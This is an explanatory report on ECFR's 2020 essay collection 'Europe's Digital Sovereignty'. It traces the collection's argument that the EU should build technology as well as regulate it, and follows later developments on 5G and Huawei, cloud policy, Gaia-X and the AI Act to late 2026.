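# "Europe's digital sovereignty": the 2020 ECFR report and its argument that Europe must build technology as well as regulate it

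## What the report is, who made it and what its terms mean

*Europe's Digital Sovereignty*, edited by Carla Hobbs, is a 99-page collection of essays on how the European Union should deal with digital technology that comes mostly from American and Chinese companies. The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a foreign-policy think tank, published it in July 2020 under the number ECFR/336. Its subtitle, "From rulemaker to superpower in the age of US-China rivalry", summarises its argument that Europe, which writes rules for other people's technology, should make more of its own.

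ECFR dates from 2007 and calls itself the first pan-European think tank. In 2020 it had offices in seven capitals and a council of over two hundred politicians, business people and other public figures. Its money came from the Open Society Foundations, other foundations, individuals and companies.

The collection opens with a preface by José María Álvarez-Pallete López, then chairman of the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica, and a foreword by the sociologist Anthony Giddens. Jeremy Shapiro, ECFR's research director at the time, wrote the introduction. Eight essays follow, and a project note by Hobbs closes the book.

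| Author | Position in 2020 | Essay | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Puddephatt | Chair, Internet Watch Foundation | Governing the internet: The makings of an EU model | Who governs the internet, and the EU's rules for it |
| Janka Oertel | Director, ECFR Asia programme | China: Trust, 5G, and the coronavirus factor | Huawei and Europe's 5G networks |
| Andrés Ortega Klein | Senior research fellow, Elcano Royal Institute | The view from Spain: The EU's bid for digital sovereignty | Investment, 5G and foreign takeovers |
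| Frances G. Burwell | Distinguished fellow, Atlantic Council | US-EU relations: A post-covid transatlantic digital agenda | American and European digital policy |
| Andrea Renda | Senior research fellow, Centre for European Policy Studies | Artificial intelligence: Towards a pan-European strategy | The EU's plans for AI and data |
| José Ignacio Torreblanca | Head of ECFR's Madrid office | Disinformation: Democracy, platforms, and foreign agents | Social media and who answers for its content |
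| Alicia Richart | Founder and chief executive, DigitalES | Broadband: Europe's silent digital ally | Fibre networks |
| Ulrike Franke | Policy fellow, ECFR | France and Germany – where do they agree on AI? | Two national AI strategies |

Telefónica also published its own edition, *Europe's digital sovereignty* by Álvarez-Pallete López, Giddens and colleagues (2020), in which Franke's essay has a different title, "France and Germany: The emergence of ethical AI".

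Three of the eight essayists worked for ECFR, and two others, Puddephatt and Ortega, sat on its council. Renda belonged to the expert group on AI that advised the European Commission, the EU's executive, and his essay describes the group's work at length. He also held the "Google Chair" for digital innovation at the College of Europe. Shapiro tells readers to expect a focus on Spain, but only Ortega and Richart discuss it at length.

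### How ECFR and Telefónica made it

The essays came out of a two-phase project called "Europe's Digital Power". The first phase ran from December 2015 to February 2017, backed by Telefónica, the bank BBVA and the mobile-phone mast operator Cellnex. Telefónica's *The "Europe's digital power" (I)* describes it as a joint project led by ECFR. Puddephatt, Torreblanca and Nika Prislan contributed a discussion paper, "The New Great Game", which treated the internet as a place where states compete for power.

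Many workshop participants disliked that idea. One warned against "a nineteenth century-inspired framing of twenty-first century digitisation", Soesanto reports in *Europe's Digital Power*, the conference report on this first phase. Soesanto still defined a country's digital power as its digital economy, including the size of its market, combined with its cyberpower, which covers both defending and attacking networks. By this definition, Estonia is a stronger cyberpower than Germany because it has less infrastructure to defend and a league of skilled volunteers to defend it. Germany is the stronger digital power because its economy is so much bigger. Soesanto conceded that participants had not agreed on what the term meant. They also disagreed about whether large European technology firms would make Europe more powerful.

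The second phase began in 2019, with Telefónica as ECFR's partner, and started from regulation. ECFR held workshops in London in May 2019, Berlin in September, Washington in October and, online, Brussels in June 2020. Hobbs puts the total attendance at over one hundred policymakers, regulators, academics, technology company staff and others. ECFR's *Can regulation save the Internet?* (2021), the summary of the London meeting, gives 20 to 25 people per workshop, under the Chatham House Rule: participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. (It also mentions a workshop in Madrid, which is missing from Hobbs's list.)

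The London discussion was almost wholly about how to regulate. Participants worried about the opaque algorithms of online platforms, and about fines so heavy that companies would delete lawful speech to be safe. A second theme had appeared by the Berlin discussion. According to the last item in ECFR's Berlin summary under the same title (2021), regulation "is not a means to all ends", and Europe also has to build up its own technology industry. The argument was stronger a month later in Washington. ECFR's *The EU as a Digital Regulatory Superpower* argues that the EU would struggle to become a true regulatory superpower in the digital field without being a digital superpower itself. The main claim of the 2020 collection was therefore already circulating before covid-19, and Hobbs presents the pandemic as having removed any lingering doubt about it.

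ECFR then invited some of the participants to write. A few had been more closely involved in the project than ordinary participants. ECFR's *Workshop* notice for a closed session on "Can regulation save the internet?" lists Puddephatt as chair and four guests, including Torreblanca and Telefónica's director of public policy.

Hobbs reports "overwhelming consensus" across the workshops that Europe must turn from a regulatory superpower into a tech superpower. This is weak evidence of what European experts in general thought, because the meetings were closed and outsiders can't tell who agreed. Three years earlier, another group of guests at the same project had disagreed on a very similar question.

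### What the sponsor wanted

Telefónica had a commercial interest in the subject. In the preface, its chairman, Álvarez-Pallete, openly asks for investment in very high capacity networks, new forms of cooperation in rolling them out, updated competition and tax policies, and "the same rules and the same obligations for the same services".

The telecoms industry has long made this last request. Its representatives had already called for a "level playing field" at the first-phase workshops, according to ECFR's web version of *Europe's digital power*. They objected that newcomers such as WhatsApp could disrupt a market without following the rules that bound established firms. A company that sells calls and text messages gains if regulators either impose the same obligations on free messaging apps or lift them from both.

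Richart's essay on broadband is closest to these interests, since it argues for treating fibre networks as part of digital sovereignty and praises the Spanish operators. Richart founded and ran DigitalES, which Hobbs's collection describes as a non-profit start-up promoting Spain's digital transformation, without naming its members or funders. Richart had also led the update of Spain's telecommunications law of 2014, which the essay partly credits for the country's network.

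ECFR thanks Telefónica by name in the acknowledgements. This is not evidence that the company dictated anyone's conclusions, and several of the essays have little to do with networks. ECFR also states that it "does not take collective positions" and that the paper represents only the views of its authors. The call for a European tech superpower, which appears in the opening summary and Hobbs's closing note, therefore does not commit any of the essayists. Some of them put at least as much hope in European regulation.

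### Digital sovereignty and strategic sovereignty

Shapiro defines digital sovereignty as the "ability to control the new digital technologies and their societal effects". This definition is wide enough for writers with quite different remedies to use the term. A government might control a technology's effects through law even if it has no firm that can make the technology, and having such firms does not guarantee control over the effects.

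Shapiro treats digital sovereignty as one part of strategic sovereignty, a broader ECFR idea that the EU and its member states should preserve their capacity to act in the world while remaining deeply interdependent with others.

Burwell makes a finer distinction. She uses "technological sovereignty" to mean secure, high-quality infrastructure and the ability to develop key technologies such as AI or supercomputing. In her account, EU rules on privacy, online content and the ethics of AI go well beyond that, because they try to govern how everyone behaves in the digital world, wherever the technology was made. Hobbs argues that Europe had plenty of these rules but too little of the technology.

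Shapiro and the other contributors do not use "digital sovereignty" to mean self-sufficiency. Ortega calls it "always a relative concept" and considers cooperation with American and Chinese companies both unavoidable and desirable. Burwell wants Europe to build it "without becoming a digital fortress". Some Americans at the Washington workshop were doubtful and asked whether "tech sovereignty" meant the capacity to act or the capacity to act alone. Europeans have not settled the matter either. After a Franco-German summit on the subject in Berlin in November 2025, *Europe's digital sovereignty crossroads* (Filer and Turrini, 2025) still urged governments to stop equating digital sovereignty with technological control and to use it to make the region more resilient.

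China's "cyber sovereignty" differs from European digital sovereignty, despite the similar name. According to Puddephatt, the Chinese government claims that each state has the right to run its own national internet under its own laws and values. In China, that means blocking and filtering what people can read, and keeping data on servers inside the country, where the authorities can access it. The European idea, as the collection presents it, keeps a shared internet and an open market, and sets conditions for companies that want to do business in that market.

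The distinction between the two is less clear in practice. In the earlier report, Soesanto complained that appeals to values the EU has endorsed "ring rather hollow" while member states advocate digital sovereignty and storing data domestically.

### Regulatory power, the Brussels effect and GDPR

In Shapiro's introduction, regulatory power is Europe's ability to use access to its market and its well-developed system for making and enforcing rules to get others to follow European practice. *Europe's Third Way in Cyberspace*, published by the Berlin institute SWP in 2019, had already credited the EU with an effective and respected role as a "regulatory power".

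The Brussels effect is the legal scholar Anu Bradford's name for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU through market forces, and the title of her 2020 book. The effect is a result of the EU's regulatory power. *Autonomy through partnerships* (2026), from the EU's Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), still uses the term, applying it to the export of standards on data protection, AI and cybersecurity, particularly to partners that want access to the EU market.

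The collection's usual example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that the EU adopted in 2016 and has applied since 25 May 2018. Five of the eight essayists bring it up, as do Shapiro and Hobbs. Puddephatt's essay sets out how it works:

- The law covers any organisation that holds the personal data of people living in the EU, wherever the organisation is based.
- For serious breaches regulators can fine it up to 4 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover or €20m, whichever is higher. A lower tier runs to 2 per cent or €10m.
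- Few multinationals will give up a market in which, as of 2019, some 90 per cent of the population used the internet. So they comply.
- Having had to build new internal procedures for Europe, companies change how they behave. Other governments watch, and copy the parts that seem to work.

The "whichever is higher" clause matters because a fixed sum would have been trivial for the largest American platforms. A company with a turnover below €500m risks a fine of up to €20m, which could ruin a small one. Above €500m, the maximum is 4% of turnover, so a group with €50bn in sales could be fined up to €2bn.

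The last step on the list, copying by other governments, is looser than the rest because no EU law compels it. Burwell's example is California, whose consumer privacy act took effect in 2020 and resembles GDPR in many ways. Companies did not comply with GDPR at once. Soesanto cites a 2016 survey by the computer maker Dell in which 97 per cent of 871 IT professionals said their companies had no plan for it.

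### Early 2020

The Commission that took office under Ursula von der Leyen in December 2019 made digital policy one of its top priorities. Von der Leyen wanted the EU to achieve "technological sovereignty in some critical technology areas". On 19 February 2020 the Commission published a statement on Europe's digital future, a white paper on AI (a consultation paper ahead of possible legislation) and a strategy for a single European market in data.

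ECIPE (2020), a Brussels think tank, wrote that France and Germany were the main countries pushing for technology sovereignty before the pandemic. It warned that the policies they favoured would disproportionately harm Europe's smaller, more open economies.

Within weeks of the package, most of Europe was in its first covid-19 lockdown, and work, school and shopping moved online. On 18 March Thierry Breton, the internal market commissioner, spoke with the head of Netflix about the strain on networks, and the company agreed to lower the data rate of its streams in Europe for 30 days. At ECFR's online Brussels workshop in June, EU officials said the pandemic had proved their digital agenda right and would strengthen the case for funding it.

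The United States was meanwhile pressing its allies to keep two Chinese equipment makers, Huawei and ZTE, out of their 5G mobile networks. European governments had mostly been reluctant to do so. In May 2020 Washington targeted Huawei's supplies instead, by requiring licences to sell it microchips that rely on American design and technology. Huawei said it was now fighting for survival. Oertel described Europe as already "caught in the crossfire".

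Hobbs argues that the EU has become the world's leading digital regulator, but that rules alone will not protect its values and interests as long as others build the technology. She therefore argues that the EU must also invest in infrastructure, skills and industry, and become a technology power in its own right.

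## 5G networks, broadband and data

Mobile networks fit poorly with the argument that Europe regulates technology made elsewhere, because two of the three main suppliers of 5G equipment in 2020, Sweden's Ericsson and Finland's Nokia, were European. The dispute was over whether European phone companies should keep buying from Huawei, the two suppliers' cheaper Chinese competitor.

### Huawei and 5G

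In Hobbs's collection, Oertel argues that the American chip restrictions of May 2020 changed the terms of this dispute. Huawei's best selling point had been good equipment, delivered quickly and at a low price. That equipment needed advanced chips, for which Huawei depended on TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer with more than half of global sales. Such sales now needed a US licence, and the Commerce Department intended to refuse most applications. Chinese factories could not make enough advanced chips in the short term to replace the lost supply. Huawei almost certainly had a stockpile, but chips quickly become outdated. Oertel also expected the company to put its home market first, since China was planning up to 600,000 new 5G base stations.

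A European government could therefore doubt Huawei even if it didn't believe the company would ever spy for Beijing, because the equipment might not arrive. Oertel called reliance on Huawei an economic gamble as well as a political and security one.

She thought a recession would have the opposite effect, tempting operators to buy the cheapest equipment, which was usually Chinese. But she suggested that the shortage of masks that spring might matter more, and cited a Körber Foundation poll in which 85 per cent of Germans wanted critical production brought home even at an economic cost.

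Oertel therefore expected that Britain, which had already banned ZTE and proposed limits on Huawei, would probably phase Huawei out over the next few years, and that many European governments might follow. She also expected Germany to matter most to the outcome inside the EU, because it had the largest telecoms market, a special relationship with China and a great deal of Chinese equipment already installed. The German government was split between ministers and officials who dealt with security and foreign policy and those who dealt with the economy, rather than along party lines.

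Ortega was more worried about the price. He writes that the number of 5G suppliers had fallen from 15 to three in a decade, leaving Huawei, Ericsson, Nokia and a few niche firms. The count is loose, since he elsewhere treats ZTE and Samsung as contenders. If governments excluded Huawei, operators would have to choose between two main suppliers, both more expensive. New entrants would help, but many in Spain suspected Washington of opposing Huawei to gain time for American companies such as Cisco, which might enter the market by buying Ericsson or Nokia. Ortega therefore saw a "contradiction between greater competition, providers, and European sovereignty". He names Telefónica, the project's sponsor, among the firms heavily invested in markets that wanted more competition.

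Oertel's forecast about Britain proved correct almost immediately. In January 2020 the British government had barred Huawei from the core of the 5G network, which routes traffic and manages subscribers, and capped its share of the rest at 35 per cent. On 14 July it banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and told them to remove existing equipment by the end of 2027. The government's reason was similar to hers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had concluded that American sanctions would force Huawei to rebuild its products around unfamiliar parts, and that it could no longer vouch for their security. The centre had been reviewing the question since May, so Oertel's forecast was a fairly safe one. Ministers expected the decision to cost up to £2bn and delay 5G by two to three years.

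Germany's government took until July 2024 to reach an agreement with Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica's German subsidiary. The operators promised to remove Huawei and ZTE components from their core networks by the end of 2026. By the end of 2029 they must also replace the Chinese software that manages the antennas and the links between them and the core, but the antennas can stay. Germany was as influential as Oertel had argued, mostly because it slowed other countries down, although some did not wait for it, including Sweden, which excluded Huawei in October 2020.

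The supply argument has held up less well, because Huawei found other chips, many of them Chinese, and kept serving European operators. Oertel had claimed only that China lacked alternatives in the short term, but a government that relied on this argument alone would have had less and less reason to exclude Huawei.

### From the toolbox to a binding rule

The EU's own instrument was the 5G toolbox of January 2020, a set of agreed but non-binding guidelines. Through it, the EU advised governments to assess each supplier's risk, keep high-risk vendors out of sensitive parts of the network and ensure that operators did not depend on a single supplier. Oertel noted that virtually all member states had reported on their measures by the spring of 2020, but few had made a final decision on high-risk vendors. In June 2023 the Commission reported that only ten of the 27 had used their powers to restrict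 or exclude such vendors. It also said that Huawei and ZTE posed materially higher risks than other suppliers.

On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed to make the policy compulsory through a revised Cybersecurity Act, known as CSA2. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) describes the main steps of the original draft:

- The Commission, or at least three member states together, could ask for an EU-wide risk assessment of a supply chain.
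- The assessment would identify the key digital assets in that chain, along with the threats to them and their weak points.
- Once the EU had published a list of high-risk suppliers, mobile operators would have at most 36 months to remove those suppliers' components from key parts of their networks.

The draft would also have let the Commission name countries as sources of digital risk. Suppliers with ties to a named country could then count as high-risk, and the EU could exclude them from essential infrastructure.

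The draft revived Ortega's worry about cost. The chief executives of 17 European operators warned that removing equipment could use up money needed for 5G and 6G, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026). The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state, which has an interest in publicising the letter, but Euronews' *European telecoms execs push back against planned Huawei crackdown* (2026) had already reported the operators' opposition in September. Governments responded by calling for the 36-month deadline to vary with the level of risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*, which cites Reuters.

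At the end of November the member states reportedly abandoned naming countries altogether because they feared economic retaliation from Beijing. They kept the power to ban or remove individual companies' equipment (Kitson, 2026, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*). The China Chamber of Commerce to the EU welcomed the change. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, said that failing to name adversaries could weaken the EU's geopolitical influence.

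In early December 2026, more than six years after the toolbox, the EU still had no binding rule in force on high-risk vendors, even though two of the world's leading suppliers were European. Oertel's essay gives part of the reason why having these suppliers was not enough. She wanted EU rules to protect them from unfair competition and Chinese takeovers, and called EU regulation "a powerful weapon in a battle that no member state can win by itself".

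### Fibre and the Spanish example

Richart argues that governments should treat fibre to the home as strategic, because countries with good fibre coped better with the lockdowns of 2020. Fibre to the home means running an optical cable all the way to a household's router, which allows speeds of about one gigabit per second.

Her figures, from an OECD report of June 2019, give fibre's share of all fixed broadband lines:

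| Country | Fibre as a share of fixed broadband lines (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Lithuania | 74.6 |
| Sweden | 68.95 |
| Latvia | 68.54 |
| Spain | 62.53 |
| Belgium | 0.98 |
| Greece | 0.16 |

France ranked twenty-fourth and Germany thirty-third, behind Mexico and Colombia. Richart calls the German result a sign of "massive underinvestment" and concludes that member states did not yet agree that broadband was strategic.

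Shapiro's introduction cites Richart but wrongly places Greece with Lithuania "among the leaders" in digital infrastructure, although Greece has the lowest figure Richart gives.

A country with little fibre can still have good internet. Belgium had a dense cable-television network that carried fast broadband, so its operators had less reason to lay fibre. Richart herself says that Britain first sped up its copper lines and turned to fibre later. The gap between town and country may be a better sign of need. In mid-2018, 83.1 per cent of EU households could get a fast connection of some kind, but only 52.3 per cent of rural households could.

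Richart credits Spain's success to cooperation between government and companies, strategic planning and stable rules. She also cites rules that made it easier for operators to run fibre through existing underground ducts, which made installation cheaper and faster. Companies also retrained their technical staff to plan and design optical networks. Telecoms firms invested €126.6bn in Spain between 1998 and 2016, and their fibre reached 31 million locations, more than in France, Germany, Britain and Italy combined. When Spain locked down in March 2020, fixed data traffic rose by 70 per cent within days, and the network handled the increase.

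Other countries could copy Spain's duct rules. The rest of Richart's argument is harder to test, because she compares Spain's results with those of its neighbours without comparing their policies, and she takes the traffic figures from an interview with Telefónica's chairman. Her evidence also supports a narrower claim than sovereignty, which is that fibre kept Spain working through a crisis. Much of that work ran on foreign software, and nearly all the services whose use she reports as soaring on the Spanish network were American, including WhatsApp, Netflix, Zoom and Google Hangouts.

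Fibre-to-the-home coverage in the EU rose from 29.6 per cent of households in mid-2018, according to Richart, to about 69 per cent by 2024, according to the Commission. Spain was then above 90 per cent and Germany still below 40. These figures include all homes that could order fibre, whether or not they do, so they aren't comparable with the OECD shares in the table.

### The 80/20 forecast

Renda writes that in 2020, 80 per cent of data was in the cloud and 20 per cent was stored locally, and that the Commission expected these proportions to reverse. More data would stay in cars, factory robots and household devices, or in small computing centres near them, an approach called edge computing.

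The Commission hoped that companies such as Google and Alibaba would become less dominant if data moved away from the central clouds that gave them much of their strength. It expected much of the new data to come from industry, health care and transport, where Europe had strong firms. It also believed that European companies were well placed to make the low-power computing systems that edge devices need. Data kept in Europe would also be easier to bring under European rules.

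The forecast that the reversal would happen by 2025 comes from the Commission's data strategy of 19 February 2020, which attributed it to the consultancy Gartner. The strategy's forecast is about where data is processed and analysed, whereas Renda refers to where it is stored. These can be different places, since a car can process its camera images on board and still send the results to an American cloud for storage.

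The strategy's own figures also weaken the inference, because even a complete reversal of the 80/20 split was unlikely to ruin the big clouds. The strategy forecast that the world's yearly output of data would grow from 33 zettabytes in 2018 to 175 in 2025 (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes). If the split applied to all of this data, central facilities would have handled 80 per cent of it in 2018, or about 26 zettabytes, and 20 per cent in 2025, or 35 zettabytes. The big clouds would therefore have had about a third more data to handle than before.

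Large AI models have since strengthened the case for very large data centres, because training such a model takes thousands of specialised chips working closely together. EPRS's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, notes that small language models can run on ordinary local computers, while training chatbot models needs high-performance computing that the cloud can supply. Edge computing, which uses small local centres that the EU calls edge nodes, has grown slowly. The EU wants 10,000 edge nodes by 2030, and the Commission estimated that there were a little over 2,000 in 2024.

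The Commission had earlier hoped that central computing would matter less. By 2025 it worried that Europe had too little of it and aimed to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years.

### Gaia-X and rules written into code

The second part of the plan was a federated cloud. Many companies would keep running their own services, following common technical specifications so that customers could combine the services and move data between them. Renda thought this would begin a new phase of the EU's influence over foreign firms, "based on software code, rather than simply law".

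The federated cloud would build European requirements into the protocols and standards for joining, beginning with privacy and later including the rules for high-risk AI. A provider that didn't meet them could not connect, whereas under GDPR a company can break the rules and a regulator may catch it afterwards. Renda says that large non-European cloud companies had already recognised that they would have to comply in order to join.

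This only works if providers need to join. Gaia-X, the Franco-German project that was supposed to provide the federation, was voluntary, so Amazon or Microsoft could go on selling to European customers outside it. Richart supported the project but was more cautious than Renda, and pointed out that its timetable, technical details, financing and governance were still undefined.

Gaia-X became an association that writes specifications, awards labels to services that meet them and supports shared data projects in particular industries, such as Catena-X for car makers. It did not produce a European cloud to rival the American ones. It admitted Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba and Huawei as members. Scaleway, a French cloud company and founding member, left in 2021 in protest at these companies' influence. In June 2026 the association called for "a practical trusted path" to digital sovereignty,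 in a statement carried by Daily Squib, *Gaia-X Welcomes the EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

European providers' share of their home cloud market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to about 15 per cent in 2022, according to Synergy Research Group, which tracks cloud spending. Synergy's July 2025 estimate was still about 15 per cent, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google together holding some 70 per cent. European providers' sales roughly tripled between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew about sixfold. Most of the fall in share came early, so Gaia-X may have arrived too late to prevent it, but there is no sign that it won back any of the lost share.

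### The Cloud and AI Development Act

On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to address the shortage of computing capacity and the dependence on foreign providers. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, had recommended such a law in his 2024 report on EU competitiveness. EPRS describes the two problems as stages of one value chain, since cloud and AI services run on computing capacity.

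The proposal sets up a sovereignty framework for public bodies, with four levels of assurance for cloud services, risk assessments and rules on what those bodies may buy. This gives the EU a large group of customers who would have to take the standards into account, which Gaia-X lacked, and providers that wanted their business would have a reason to comply.

Foreign suppliers object to this. Peters (2026), in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, gives the response of CCIA, a technology industry lobby, on the day of the proposal. Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, argue instead that the law would change too little. They say it presents reliance on foreign clouds as a question of sovereignty but handles it with the tools of information security. They think it is more likely to preserve the status quo than to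 let governments use their purchasing to build up an open European alternative.

The second criticism looks more serious for anyone who shares Hobbs's aim. A ministry can use a security test to identify which services are safe enough to buy, but the test doesn't create a European company able to offer them. The proposal was still before the European Parliament in November 2026, and Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that members were pressing for less dependence on foreign providers.

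## Artificial intelligence and online platforms

In 2020, Europe had no social media or search company comparable to Ericsson or Nokia in telecoms, and it was already behind the United States and China in AI. The essays on these subjects in Hobbs's collection therefore present regulation as a large part of the remedy. Renda, Puddephatt and Torreblanca wanted European rules to change how foreign companies behave, while Franke asked whether France and Germany wanted the same things from AI.

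### Trustworthy AI and the AI Act

Renda dates the EU's debate on AI to 2017, when the European Parliament passed a resolution that focused almost entirely on the risks. The Commission took a more positive view in April 2018 and announced a 52-member expert group that included Renda. In April 2019 the group published guidelines for "trustworthy AI", after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) defines such AI as lawful, ethical and robust, both technically and in its social setting. A system must meet all three conditions, so a recruitment program that obeys the law but keeps making mistakes would fail.

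The group drew four principles from this definition: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Explicability means people affected by a decision can trace, as far as possible, how the system reached it. The group turned the principles into seven requirements and a checklist for developers.

The guidelines were voluntary, but in June 2019 the group recommended a compulsory assessment for private-sector AI that could significantly affect people's lives. It also asked for an international moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons and tight limits on systems that track people's faces or emotions. Renda saw the compulsory assessment as the foundation of a new legal system based on risk.

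The Commission adopted much of this approach in its *White Paper On Artificial Intelligence* (February 2020), which called trustworthiness "a prerequisite" for the uptake of AI. The proposed rules would apply only to high-risk uses, in sectors such as health care, transport, policing and the courts. They would cover training data, record-keeping, information for users, accuracy and human oversight. Some foreign governments worried that developers might have to retrain their systems on European data before selling them in Europe.

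The AI Act, proposed by the Commission in April 2021 and in force since August 2024, largely follows this plan. It bans a few uses, including social scoring and most emotion recognition at work. It requires data suited to the place where people will use the system, but not retraining on European data. Recital 27 still describes the expert group's seven principles as non-binding, but several of them, such as human oversight and transparency, became legal duties for high-risk systems. The Act does not include the moratorium on autonomous weapons because it excludes military AI.

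The white paper had sorted AI by use, which works badly for a model that can both write poems and screen job applicants. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, lawmakers added separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. These duties have applied since August 2025.

### The Digital Omnibus

Most of the high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July and postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety laws.

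The opening recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) give the official reasons: the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national bodies that would supervise them. The Commission had wanted the duties to start only once it had confirmed that the standards and other tools were ready. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan around, although the standards could be late again.

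The amendment also weakened the rule on staff training, so that companies must support their staff in learning about AI but no longer have to ensure that they understand it well enough. But it banned AI systems for making child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. During the delay, a job applicant rejected by a faulty system will lack safeguards they would have had under the original timetable, so the EU's claim that the changes don't reduce protection is hard to accept for that period.

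### Influence abroad

Renda thought, however, that investment and military programmes in the United States and China would dwarf the EU's efforts unless the EU built a broad international alliance. If that failed, he expected either a smaller coalition of like-minded countries that excluded China and Russia, or a deeper split in the internet.

The smaller coalition formed, at least for a while. The Global Partnership on AI, which Renda described as stalled, had already launched in June 2020, with the United States as a founding member and without China. In September 2024 the EU, Britain and the United States signed a Council of Europe convention on AI, though it is far less detailed than the AI Act. Five months later, under Donald Trump, the United States declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit.

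Few governments have copied the AI Act. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, cites Peru and finds similar frameworks in preparation only in Canada and Brazil. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* finds European influence in the US state of Colorado's law, but says China has mostly taken its own approach and South Korea and Japan have concentrated on innovation.

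Companies may be paying more attention to the EU AI Act than governments are. Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports research in which nearly half the companies that cited the Act in their governance disclosures were from outside the EU. Hajdari says these companies have no legal obligation to follow it, but some may, because the Act also covers foreign firms that sell AI systems in Europe. Citing the Act in a disclosure also doesn't show that a company complies with it.

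The AI Act has not repeated the success of GDPR, at least among lawmakers. This is roughly what Renda feared, although it is hard to tell how much the lack of an alliance contributed, as opposed to the Act's complexity and repeated changes.

### France, Germany and the ethics of AI

National governments still make many of the decisions about building AI and nearly all decisions about using it in war. Franke therefore compares the strategies of France and Germany. By her count, at least 18 of the 27 EU member states had a national AI strategy or similar document by May 2020. Her list includes the United Kingdom, which had left the EU in January, so the correct figure is at least 17.

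The mathematician Cédric Villani led the team that wrote France's 2018 AI strategy. The team worried that France and Europe were already "cybercolonies" in many respects, and it wanted European cooperation mainly as a way to stay independent of the United States and China. The team thought transport suited a European scheme but health, defence and the environment did not, although involving Germany would be useful. Defence was one of its four priority sectors, and in September 2019 France became the first European country to publish a military AI strategy.

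The German government's AI strategy of November 2018 had an economic aim, which was to help the country's small and medium-sized manufacturers keep their lead. The ministries of education and research, economy and energy, and labour and social affairs led the work. The strategy mentions Europe some 90 times, but Franke finds almost none of the French concern with power in it. Its only sentence on defence leaves military research to the ministry responsible.

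Franke also contrasts public opinion in Germany and France. In one poll, 69 per cent of Germans expected AI to destroy a "massive number of jobs", while in another, 73 per cent of French people had a positive view of AI. The two polls asked different questions, so they are poor evidence that Germans were more pessimistic than the French.

She feared that the disagreement over defence would hamper joint weapons projects, especially the Future Combat Air System, a planned fighter aircraft with accompanying drones. By late 2025 that project was in serious trouble, but mostly because Dassault and Airbus were disputing who would lead the work. German reluctance about military AI had faded after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In 2023 Germany chose Helsing, a Munich AI company, and Sweden's Saab to supply AI for the Eurofighter's electronic warfare equipment.

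France and Germany did agree on ethical AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) likewise recommended aligning national strategies and engaging other countries on ethics, in a study published the same month as the ECFR collection. Franke writes that the EU saw ethics as a way to set standards that foreigners would follow, and to give European companies a commercial advantage as customers came to care more about privacy and good conduct. She calls the second purpose "somewhat more contested".

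These two aims conflict. If foreign companies adopt European standards, those standards no longer distinguish European companies. Otherwise, European companies may be more trusted but also have higher costs. A company could still gain from having complied early, or from a reputation that rivals cannot easily copy. But the chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, evidently didn't expect the rules to give them much of an advantage, since in July 2025 they asked the EU to pause the AI Act for two years.

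### Money, models and computing

The Commission's €20bn a year for AI was a target for public and private investment combined, as Franke writes. Ortega mistakenly describes it as "an annual budget of €20 billion" earmarked by the Commission, and points out that Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent more than that on research alone. The comparison is worse for Europe when only the EU's own money is counted. Burwell gives €9.2bn for the planned Digital Europe programme, or about €1.3bn a year over the seven-year EU budget, and that had to cover supercomputing and other technologies as well.

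In February 2025, the Commission similarly promised to mobilise €200bn for AI. Companies and investors had pledged €150bn of this, and much of the rest was existing public money. For comparison, private AI investment in the United States was $109bn in 2024 alone, according to Stanford University's AI Index.

Europe has also fallen behind in AI models. The same index counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from Europe. In late 2026 the leading commercial models were American and the best ones available for download were Chinese. Mistral remained Europe's best-known developer. In September 2025 it raised €1.7bn, mostly from ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines. That was a large sum for Europe but much less than its American rivals were raising.

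Europe's position is better in publicly funded computing. By October 2025 the EU had selected 19 "AI factories", centres that give researchers and companies access to public supercomputers and technical help. Jupiter, Europe's most powerful supercomputer, opened in Germany in September 2025 with about 24,000 advanced chips. The Commission also wants up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each, supported by a €20bn fund. The American company xAI built a cluster of that size in 2024. Jupiter's AI chips come from Nvidia, which is also American, so even Europe's public computing depends on imported technology.

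ECFR has become more pessimistic. Its *Control-Alt-Deliver* reports that more than four-fifths of the EU's digital infrastructure, products and services come from abroad, and that the EU's share of the world market for information and communications technology fell from 21.8 per cent in 2013 to 11.3 per cent in 2022. Calderaro and Blumfelde (2022) concluded in *Artificial intelligence and EU security* that, without a leading AI industry or a coherent defence strategy, the EU had few tools other than regulation for leading the world on AI standards.

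### Platforms as editors

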